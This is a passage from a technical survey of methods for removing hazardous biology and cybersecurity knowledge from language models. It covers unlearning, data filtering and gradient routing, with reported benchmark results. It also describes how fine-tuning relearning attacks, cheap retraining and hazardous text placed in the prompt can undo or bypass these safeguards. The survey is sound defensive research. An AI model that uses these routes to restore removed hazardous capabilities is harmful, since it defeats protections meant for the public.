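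ELM changes a weight matrix by adding a low-rank update $BA$, where $B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ a short, wide one, instead of adjusting every number independently. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-4 update takes 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million. ROME's edit is also a low-rank update, with rank 1. Restricting ELM to low-rank updates matters because, without the restriction, it lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score to 25.4% but also lowered its MMLU score to 45.2%.

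Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 passages of up to 700 characters for biology and 1,000 for cybersecurity. The results below are the percentages of correct answers before and after the further training.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 |
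| Qwen2.5 32B, no fluency term | 82.7 → 32.7 | 61.8 → 27.5 | 80.8 → 78.8 |

On Zephyr-7B, RMU did about as well as ELM by these measures, but the model wrote more fluently after ELM. Gandikota and colleagues measured fluency by having another model compute the perplexity of each model's answers to questions about the removed domains. Perplexity was 6.0 for the original model, 10.9 after ELM and 24.8 after RMU. The order reversed on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 7.4 for ELM and 3.0 for RMU, but there RMU had left the biology score at 46.2%, so the model could still say a good deal about biology.

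That weak result for RMU is somewhat suspect. Xu and colleagues used RMU to lower the score to 28.4% on a Llama 3 8B model with nearly the same starting scores, and with a smaller loss on MMLU. People tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, and the two RMU results differ by 18 points, which is more than most of the differences between methods.

The literary domain was Harry Potter, with 3,000 extracts from the novels as the forget set. Llama 2 7B Chat correctly answered 66.4% of four-option questions about the books before ELM and 38.3% afterwards, while its MMLU score fell from 47.0% to 45.3%. After RMU, it answered 51.0% of the Harry Potter questions correctly. An earlier model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained specifically to forget Harry Potter scored 58.6%. ELM's score was the lowest of the three, but it was still 13 points above guessing, a worse result than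 ELM achieved on biology.

### Suppressing features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally each feature responds to one recognisable topic, so a developer could find the features for virology and suppress them. Early versions were not competitive with RMU. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) clamps features, or sets them to a fixed value, only where the text warrants it. The argument for this approach is that people can inspect the chosen features but can't read RMU's weight changes, and that it avoids computing gradients over both datasets, as RMU must. But it requires training the autoencoder first. Clamping also happens while the model runs, so anyone who holds the weights can leave it out, as they can with the filters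 of Li, Sun and Weng.

Feature selection is now also used in weight training. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing all features alike, even though hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap inside the network. It proposes a version that chooses which features to disturb.

### Why the knowledge returns

Further training can undo all of these methods to some degree. When Gandikota and colleagues trained their edited Zephyr-7B on the original forget set, its biology score rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, about a third of the way back to the original 64.4%. Its cybersecurity score rose only from 27.2% to 29.4%. Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can also reverse unlearning by accident, as Xiao and colleagues note, so an attacker may not need hazardous text.

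Their explanation concerns the directions in which unlearning moves a model's activations. They recorded the feed-forward activations of Llama 3.1 8B on the forget set and applied principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. The first few components accounted for most of the variation. Gradient ascent changed the activations mainly along these dominant components and changed them very little along the minor ones. A relearning attack then reversed the changes along the dominant components, often by more than 90%, but reversed a much smaller share of the changes along the minor ones.

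A simplified analysis, which treats the network as if it responded linearly to small changes in its weights, gives a formula for the share of the change that an attack reverses along component $k$:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-a\,\sigma_k^2\,T).$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $T$ is the number of training steps in the attack and $a$ is a positive constant. If an attack has reversed 99% of the change along one component, it has reversed only about 4.5% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. The dominant components reflect what many texts on the subject have in common, so training on nearly any related text moves the model back along them. Minor components hold details of particular passages, and the updates from different passages tend to cancel.

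Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which Xiao and colleagues published in May 2026, tries to concentrate the damage where an attacker will find it hard to repair. It removes the mean activation and the top components from each state before computing the loss. For RMU this gives

$$P_\perp(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h, v_k\rangle v_k, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\sum_{t \in x}\|P_\perp(h(t)) - c\,u\|^2,$$

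where $v_0$ is the direction of the mean, the other $v_k$ are the top components, and the angle brackets measure how far $h$ extends along each.

Xiao and colleagues also combined MCU with two methods by Sondej and Yang. MLP Breaking trains the feed-forward blocks to give outputs at right angles to their original ones. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) removes dominant components from the gradient before each update. The table gives results for biology on Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 64.0% on the biology questions and 65.1% on MMLU before unlearning. Xiao and colleagues attacked each model by training it on four fifths of the forget set, then tested it on the rest.

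| Method | After unlearning | After the attack | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0 | 48.7 | 46.5 |
| RMU + CIR | 27.9 | 47.6 | 63.7 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2 | 39.5 | 63.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

The best combination is impressive, since the attacked model did hardly better than guessing, but MCU accounts for only part of this result. Adding MCU to RMU or MLP Breaking alone made a difference of about one point, and CIR produced the large fall for MLP Breaking, from 58.8% to 29.7%. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after the attack, which can make a method look better if it removes less knowledge to begin with. On cybersecurity, adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR cut the gap from 17.0 points to 5.7, but half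 of that reduction came from a higher score before the attack (25.9% instead of 20.2%).

A further experiment supports the explanation. Removing the top components left the biology score at 26.4% after the attack, compared with 29.3% for components from the middle of the ranking and 29.7% for random directions. On cybersecurity, the figures were 31.6%, 36.9% and 37.6%. But removing only two directions left the biology score at 36.7% after the attack, worse than without MCU, and leaving out the mean did similar harm. Xiao and colleagues tested resistance to relearning but not to jailbreaks, and their formula assumes an attacker with a limited number of steps.

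### Training a new model on the unlearned one's outputs

All the methods described so far start from weights that once held the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report an experiment suggesting that this is the underlying cause of the problem. They trained a small model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, with Korean as the domain to remove, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the first model to copy the oracle's predictions on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. No unlearning method could do better if judged by the model's outputs alone.

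The copy still relearned Korean much faster than the oracle did. A network that started from random weights and was trained to copy the same oracle learned Korean at about the oracle's speed. The result was the same for arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. This raises doubts about ELM, which also trains an existing model towards an ideal set of outputs, because matching the right outputs doesn't clear the old knowledge out of the weights.

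People who need unlearning don't have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning, and trained a new network on that model's outputs, a procedure known as distillation. The new network learned what the unlearned model could still do. It mostly didn't acquire the knowledge that the unlearned model held but no longer expressed, because that knowledge didn't appear in the outputs. This worked with gradient difference, RMU, and MaxEnt, which trains a model to give all tokens equal probability on the forget set. In some cases the new network resisted relearning almost as well as one trained on filtered data.

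The distilled network can only be as good as its teacher. In the arithmetic test, before distillation, RMU left 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to forget, while MaxEnt left 80% and 1.3%. Distillation helped less after RMU than after MaxEnt.

Training a fresh network costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), sets the student's starting weights to

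$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is the random noise that would normally initialise a new network. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, the student keeps 40% of every weight and receives noise at 6% of the usual size. It then learns from the undamaged unlearned model until it behaves the same way. More damage gives more resistance to relearning and takes longer to repair.

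At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering needs a decision about every document. These figures come from the language and arithmetic tests. Lee and colleagues also report that UNDO made unlearning more robust on WMDP. Virology is harder to separate from cell biology than Korean is from English or multiplication is from addition, so a model that has unlearned virology will probably be a worse teacher to copy than one that has unlearned Korean or multiplication.

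### Layer, strength, retain data and compute

The choice among these methods depends first on who will have the weights. RMU or ELM may be enough if users can only send prompts and the service doesn't let them fine-tune the model. A developer who plans to publish the weights has to assume that somebody will retrain them, and in that case there is better evidence for CIR with MCU, or for distillation.

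The results favor early layers. Dang and colleagues found layers 3 to 10 effective for RMU on Zephyr-7B, and Gandikota and colleagues chose layers 4 to 7 for ELM. Settings don't transfer reliably, even between closely related models. In the ELM experiments, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by only one point, but it lowered the score of Mistral 7B, the model from which Zephyr was made, from 59.7% to 27.1%. The Mistral result was the best run from a search over layers and learning rates.

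The strength of removal is controlled by $c$ in RMU, by the multiple $\beta$ in its adaptive version, and by both $\eta$ and the weight on the forgetting term in ELM. Increasing the strength usually reduces general ability, though not always immediately. On Llama 3 8B, raising the weight on ELM's forgetting term from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the biology score from 43% to 34% and left MMLU at 62%. It makes sense to raise the strength until the retained abilities begin to decline, then go back a step.

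Some retain data is necessary. Without its retain term, ELM reduced Zephyr-7B to 23.6% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing. It is less clear which data to use. Li and colleagues used Wikitext, but their model got worse at introductory virology. Xiao and colleagues used web text matched to each domain, and their combinations with CIR kept MMLU within two points of the original on biology and cybersecurity. A developer using such a method has less reason to avoid retain data close to the target, but would still need to check the neighbouring subjects one by one.

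Distillation needs far more compute than RMU, close to that of the original training run. Dang and colleagues ran RMU for 500 updates on two graphics cards, with four passages of at most 768 tokens in each update, so the model saw no more than about 1.5 million tokens of hazardous text. For a company that distils its large models into cheaper ones anyway, unlearning the large model first adds little compute. Anyone else who is prepared to use 60–80% of the compute needed for retraining should also consider retraining in full and leaving the domain out of the data.

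## Leaving the domain out of the training data

A developer training their own model can remove texts about a domain before training. Unlearning methods all start with a model that has already learned the domain, and further training after unlearning tends to restore that knowledge. A model trained on filtered data has no such knowledge to restore, as long as the filter catches nearly all the relevant texts and the model can't infer the missing knowledge.

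### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues tried this on the hazardous biology that WMDP covers. Their filter has two stages:

1. A blocklist of 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", flags every document that contains at least two of them. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, extracted the terms from papers in the WMDP forget set.
2. A classifier reads the flagged documents and returns the harmless ones to the training data. O'Brien and colleagues made it by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small text model, on 198,184 labelled documents.

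The first stage only looks up strings, so it takes very little compute, and it clears more than 91% of documents without needing the second. Using both stages throughout still took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and exam-style questions. The filtered models were trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

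Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 WMDP questions that three other models all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. In a second test, the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing scores about 25% on the first three tests.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
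|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist only, then both stages in the final phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when they couldn't compare the answers, and general ability hardly changed. But even the unfiltered model didn't know much hazardous biology. It scored 52.8% on the full set of questions, compared with 82.7% for Qwen2.5 32B before ELM. The same filter's effect on a model that learns more from each document is less certain.

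The main result was that the filtered models resisted later training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards was Circuit Breaking, which trains a finished model to make its activations on hazardous text perpendicular to the original ones. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid Circuit Breaking but taught the filtered models no hazardous biology.

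### What precision and recall mean for a million documents

A filter's precision is the share of flagged documents that belong to the target. Its recall is the share of target documents that it flags. On a test set of 30,330 documents, the blocklist had a precision of 44.0% and a recall of 98.2%. Used alone, it removed 8.42% of the web documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures as evidence that filtering is imprecise. It attributes them to a classifier, but they describe the blocklist without its second stage.

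The blocklist would remove 84,200 out of a million documents. How many of those are harmless depends on how common the target is, so the table shows two cases.

| | If precision is 44.0% | If 1% of documents are on target |
|---|---|---|
| Target documents removed | 37,000 | 9,800 |
| Harmless documents removed | 47,200 | 74,400 |
| Target documents missed | 700 | 200 |

The first case is hard to believe, because it implies that nearly 4% of the web is about hazardous biology. Target documents made up 36% of the test set, and many of the others were biology papers or web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. The second case is probably closer to the truth. When O'Brien and colleagues set the second-stage classifier to remove only documents it rated more likely hazardous than not, the filter removed 0.94% of the web documents. On that estimate, about 88% of what the blocklist removes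 is harmless.

This loss barely affected scores on the general tests, although O'Brien and colleagues accept that it may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure. The missed documents are also a concern, because a miss rate of 180 per million would leave over 70,000 hazardous documents in the web corpus of about 410 million. The true number could be higher, because the test set was mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and hazardous knowledge also appears in forum posts and lecture notes.

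### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole text, even if only one paragraph is about the domain. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead, partly because models can learn from fragments. For example, GPT-2 learned some basic French from an English corpus in which French appeared only as occasional phrases.

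As a test, they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, virology and neurology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or non-medical genetics. They used two versions of the filter. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

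Nobody has a large corpus with a label on every token, so Rathi and Radford made one in three steps:

1. They took a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, and had one language model describe what each of its roughly 16,000 features responds to. A second model judged which descriptions were medical. After they discarded the poorly described features, 600 remained.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly (four standard deviations above their average).
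3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. In "insert the catheter", this can bring in the whole phrase where the second step might catch only "catheter".

Running a model with 9 billion parameters over an entire training corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled only a sample and used 8.2 million tokens of it to train a small classifier. A word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security depending on the words on either side, so the classifier combines two small language models, one reading forwards and one reading backwards. Rathi and Radford trained both models on equal parts medical papers and educational web pages. A linear classifier on top of the two models reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for one built on the larger ModernBERT-Large.

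Medical tokens were widely scattered, with at least one in about 77% of documents. A document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. Removing the flagged documents would therefore discard as many harmless tokens as medical ones, and would leave all the medical tokens in the other 82% of documents. Filtering individual tokens avoids most of both errors. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering damaged the prediction of medical text as much as document filtering did, but damaged the prediction of biology text less.

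### A 7,000-fold slowdown

The effect grew with the size of the model. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured their loss on medical papers (the logarithm of perplexity). For each filtered model, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is the ratio

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}\quad\text{at equal loss on the forget domain.}$$

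The largest models trained with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as unfiltered models trained with about 30 times less compute. With token removal, the factor was over 7,000. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, and the two grew together in these models, so one 7,000th of the compute corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, trained on 84 times less text. By this estimate, the model with 1.8 billion parameters trained with token removal predicts medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million.

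The slowdown grows with scale because larger models improve at medicine faster without filtering than with it. On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. When the models answered health questions in their own words, another model judged the answers correct at most a tenth as often after token filtering as without any filter. One model with token filtering attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Document filtering reduced the rate of correct answers less. Biology scores fell slightly, but scores on science and humanities questions outside biology and medicine didn't fall.

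An attacker can restore the ability with less than 7,000 times as much compute. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. Models trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as models treated with RMU, while those trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model that knows no medicine can still recognise medical questions well enough to learn to refuse them. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it didn't refuse noticeably more of the ordinary ones. The model with document filtering learned the distinction badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

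Their explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This also limits what it can learn. Classifiers trained on the activations of filtered models could separate medical from other text but were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer might therefore have trouble getting a model to refuse questions about one removed subject and respond differently to another.

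Filtering has worked less well against toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data without toxic and harmful text, and these models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on exact scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while toxic language doesn't require precise knowledge. If so, filtering is better suited to removing knowledge of a domain than to changing how a model tends to behave.

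### Noisy labels

Any filter run over a whole corpus makes mistakes. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

They recommend making a poor classifier more aggressive. Lowering its threshold removes nearly all of the target text and much harmless text too, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. This worked in models up to 521 million parameters, although the most aggressive filters lowered performance on everything. The labels don't have to be very detailed, since token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. Shilov and colleagues instead direct hazardous text into parameters that they later delete. In their tests, this method was less affected by labelling errors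 than filtering was.

### Supplying the missing text in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers, each easy to answer with the abstract and hard without it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding Circuit Breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no defence stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

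O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can give the model the right passage, or a tool to find it, could read the passage themselves. That is a fair answer for a single fact, but less convincing for a capable model that can combine fifty papers into a plan, which the person may not be able to do. Rathi and Radford point out that such a model would have to reason at length about the subject, which gives a monitoring system more to detect. This helps only when the developer runs the model, since nobody monitors a copy on someone else's computer.

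The same weakness can be useful to a developer who does control access. She could give trusted virologists a database that the model reads from and withhold it from everyone else.

### What a model can infer, and what relearning costs

The newest evidence on inference comes from biology models that read protein sequences instead of sentences. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models ranked mutations in viral proteins by their effect. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation with laboratory results rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On this test, the filtered models therefore gained about 36% as much from scale as the unfiltered ones, though the uncertainty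 is wide (13% to 60%). They could presumably draw on related proteins from other organisms.

The damage was also uneven, with most of it in the retrovirus family and hardly any in the family that includes influenza. The filter would have done almost nothing for someone worried about influenza, even though its average effect looks substantial.

Filtering still became more effective as the models grew, as it did for medicine. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses.

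Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins, and restoring the largest model took at most about $80 of rented computing. They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had already conceded that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training, but argued that the real obstacle is the data, since collections like WMDP are expensive to make. Filtering therefore protects against someone who would have to assemble such a collection, but it does little to stop a model from relearning viral proteins if their sequences are in public databases.

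### Models that already exist

Filtering can't help with a model that is already trained, or with copies that people have downloaded. It is also hard to add partway through training. Rathi and Radford found filtering about ten times less effective when they began it after 40% of the training run. If a developer later decides that the boundary of the domain was wrong, she has to train the model again. A computing contract worth $476,000 covered the training runs for *Deep Ignorance*, whose models were well behind the best of their size.

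Companies that train a new model every few months can filter the domain out of the next model's training data at little extra cost. They can also train the filtered model first, then add the removed texts back for a second version reserved for trusted users. For an existing model, the closest substitute is to unlearn the domain and distil the result into a new network, as Lee and colleagues did.

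### What developers report

In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. The score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this 2.9-point drop as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing. Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant loss.

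Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy on labelled examples was a poor guide to how well a filter works. Their best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, but it was too expensive to run on everything, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model. When they added a prompted classifier as a second check, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents they used to compare the classifiers. They don't say whether Anthropic trained any released Claude model on filtered data.

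O'Brien and colleagues cite documents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that mention filtering training data for harmful content, but say that none gives precise details of what the company removed, how much, by what method, or how it checked the result. Developers of biology models have been more specific about what they leave out. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and that the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins.

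## Confining the domain to parameters that can be deleted

One way to remove a domain is to reserve part of the network for it, steer what the model learns about the domain into that part during training, and delete that part afterwards. Filtering the training data misses some of the target texts, and the model learns from those. Pruning after ordinary training comes too late to control where in the network the ability is stored.

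### Gradient routing and absorption

The general technique comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. In ordinary training, a procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the model's error and computes a gradient for each weight, which shows how to change the weight to reduce the error. Gradient routing leaves the forward computation alone but blocks some gradients on the way back, depending on the text. If $a$ is a neuron's activation and $m$ its mask for the current text, the network uses

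$$\tilde a = m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(a),$$

where $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but lets no gradient through. The value of $\tilde a$ is therefore always $a$. With $m = 1$, the text can change the weights that produced the activation, and with $m = 0$ it can't.

Filtering the data with the same labels would be simpler than routing. The argument for routing is what Cloud and colleagues call absorption, the tendency of a model to store unlabelled domain text in the parameters reserved for labelled text. Suppose that only half of the virology papers have labels. Training on those papers makes the reserved neurons respond to virology. When the model then trains on an unlabelled virology paper, these neurons are already active and help to predict it, so much of the learning happens there. If the labelled papers had been filtered out instead, learning from the unlabelled paper would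 be spread across the whole network.

In the clearest illustration, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model on web text. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradients to all but one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension were forms of "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and other places, although they had not blocked gradients for those other places.

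They then used routing to remove a topic from a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the data. Their procedure, Expand, Route, Ablate, adds neurons to some layers, reduces the learning rate of the original neurons on selected tokens from the forget set, and deletes the added neurons after training. A few steps of training on the other stories repair the damage from the deletion. When only part of the forget set had labels, this method did better than every alternative they tried, including filtering. But keywords define this forget set exactly, so its boundaries are much clearer than those of virology.

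### How SGTM divides the network

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). Before training, they reserve 64 feed-forward neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in every layer for the domain. They divide the training data into three groups and treat each differently.

| Training text | Forward computation | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the domain | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
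| Confidently labelled as something else | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

The first rule keeps the rest of the network from learning from labelled domain text. The second trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights, so that deleting them later does little harm. Unlabelled text gets no special treatment, so knowledge from any domain text in this group reaches the reserved weights only through absorption. At the end of training, SGTM permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

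SGTM masks the gradients of weights, whereas Cloud and colleagues masked those of activations. Blocking the gradient at an activation also keeps it from reaching earlier layers, which disturbs their training. It still lets domain text change a neuron's output vector, because the gradient for that vector doesn't pass through the activation. The difference between the methods was large in the Wikipedia experiment described below, where the model trained with activation masking finished at about the level that a model trained on filtered data had reached after 20% of its run.

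### Removing Spanish and biology

The first SGTM experiment trained a model with 64 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and in Spanish translation, with Spanish as the domain to remove. Shilov and colleagues withheld the labels from a growing share of the Spanish stories to imitate a classifier that misses some Spanish text. Filtering got worse quickly once even a few Spanish stories slipped through, while SGTM got worse much more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM removed the language almost as well as a perfect filter. Its English was somewhat worse, at about the level that the model trained with the 99% filter had reached after 80% of its training.

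They also measured how much Spanish escaped into the rest of the network:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in training}}.$$

When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without any mask. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because an ordinary model learns from everything the filter misses. Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed at or below 2% until 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled.

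Leakage was also lower in larger models, but the largest one tested is tiny by current standards. The evidence about the mechanism is mixed. Spanish text without masks changed the reserved weights far more than English text did, which fits absorption. But it changed the remaining weights almost as much as English text did, so the size of the updates alone doesn't explain why so little Spanish leaked.

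Spanish is easy to separate from English because the two share few words. For a harder test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so they contained a real classifier's errors. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

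Each model's performance is expressed as the amount of compute an ordinary model would need to match it. A compute penalty of 10% means the model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model trained with 10% less compute. A negative penalty means it does better than an ordinary model trained with the full amount.

| Method | Cost on medicine, chemistry and environment | Cost on general knowledge |
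|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 38% | 5–6% |

On biology, the SGTM model performed about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the compute, and the filtered models about as well as one trained with 4–5%. SGTM removed slightly more knowledge of biology than the strict filter and kept considerably more of the neighbouring subjects. The same pattern appeared when the target was articles on the military and warfare.

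Shilov and colleagues put SGTM's compute penalty on general knowledge at 5% in some places and 6% in others. The difference is larger for a developer choosing between SGTM and filtering, because the filtered models trained for just as many steps, with other articles replacing the removed ones. By these estimates, the weakly filtered model matched an ordinary model trained with 110% of the compute, and the SGTM model matched one trained with about 95%.

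### Relearning after SGTM

Shilov and colleagues tested how well the removal lasted by fine-tuning each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied to the finished model | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

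SGTM lasted seven times as long as RMU under attack, but had no real advantage over filtering. It tied with the strict filter and lasted slightly longer than the weak one. But the SGTM model was also slightly worse at general knowledge, so Shilov and colleagues attacked filtered models whose training they had stopped at the same level of general knowledge. In this fairer comparison, the SGTM model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one. Its error on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge was only superficially removed.

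The main reason to choose SGTM over filtering is therefore that labels are noisy. In further tests on Spanish, SGTM removed more than filtering did at most error rates, and its advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the target. A developer whose filter catches nearly everything has little reason to use the extra compute SGTM needs, but with hazardous knowledge she can't be sure how much the filter misses.

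### Full and reduced versions of one model

A single training run could in principle give a developer both a full version of a model for trusted users and a reduced version for everyone else. The standard form of SGTM doesn't achieve this, because its full version is poor at biology. Before deletion, the Wikipedia model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. The reserved part of the model is small, and training on labelled biology articles doesn't change the rest.

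Looser masks improve the full version's performance on the domain but make removal less thorough, because what the shared weights learn from the domain stays in the reduced version. When Shilov and colleagues reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology data also update the token embeddings and the neurons' output weights, the full version's penalty on biology fell from 85% to 30%. Deleting the reserved part raised the penalty to 88%, compared with 95% for filtering.

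Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several domains at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives each layer a large feed-forward block called the core and a smaller module for each domain. The output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 for a module that is switched on and 0 for one that is off. The core is always on. With four modules, a provider can offer 16 combinations, such as cybersecurity for one customer and virology with nuclear physics for another.

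During training, a batch of virology text passes through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, and it updates the core and the other shared weights with a probability the developer chooses. General text always updates the core, and a random module is occasionally switched on so that the core learns to work with it. In the main experiment, half of the domain batches updated the core, so GRAM restricts domain updates to the shared weights much less than SGTM does.

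Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, scientific papers and code, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four domains. The domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They compared GRAM with five models trained on separately filtered data, one with none of the four domains and four with one domain each. GRAM's performance was close to that of all five, on both the domains to keep and the domains to remove, using a fifth of the training compute.

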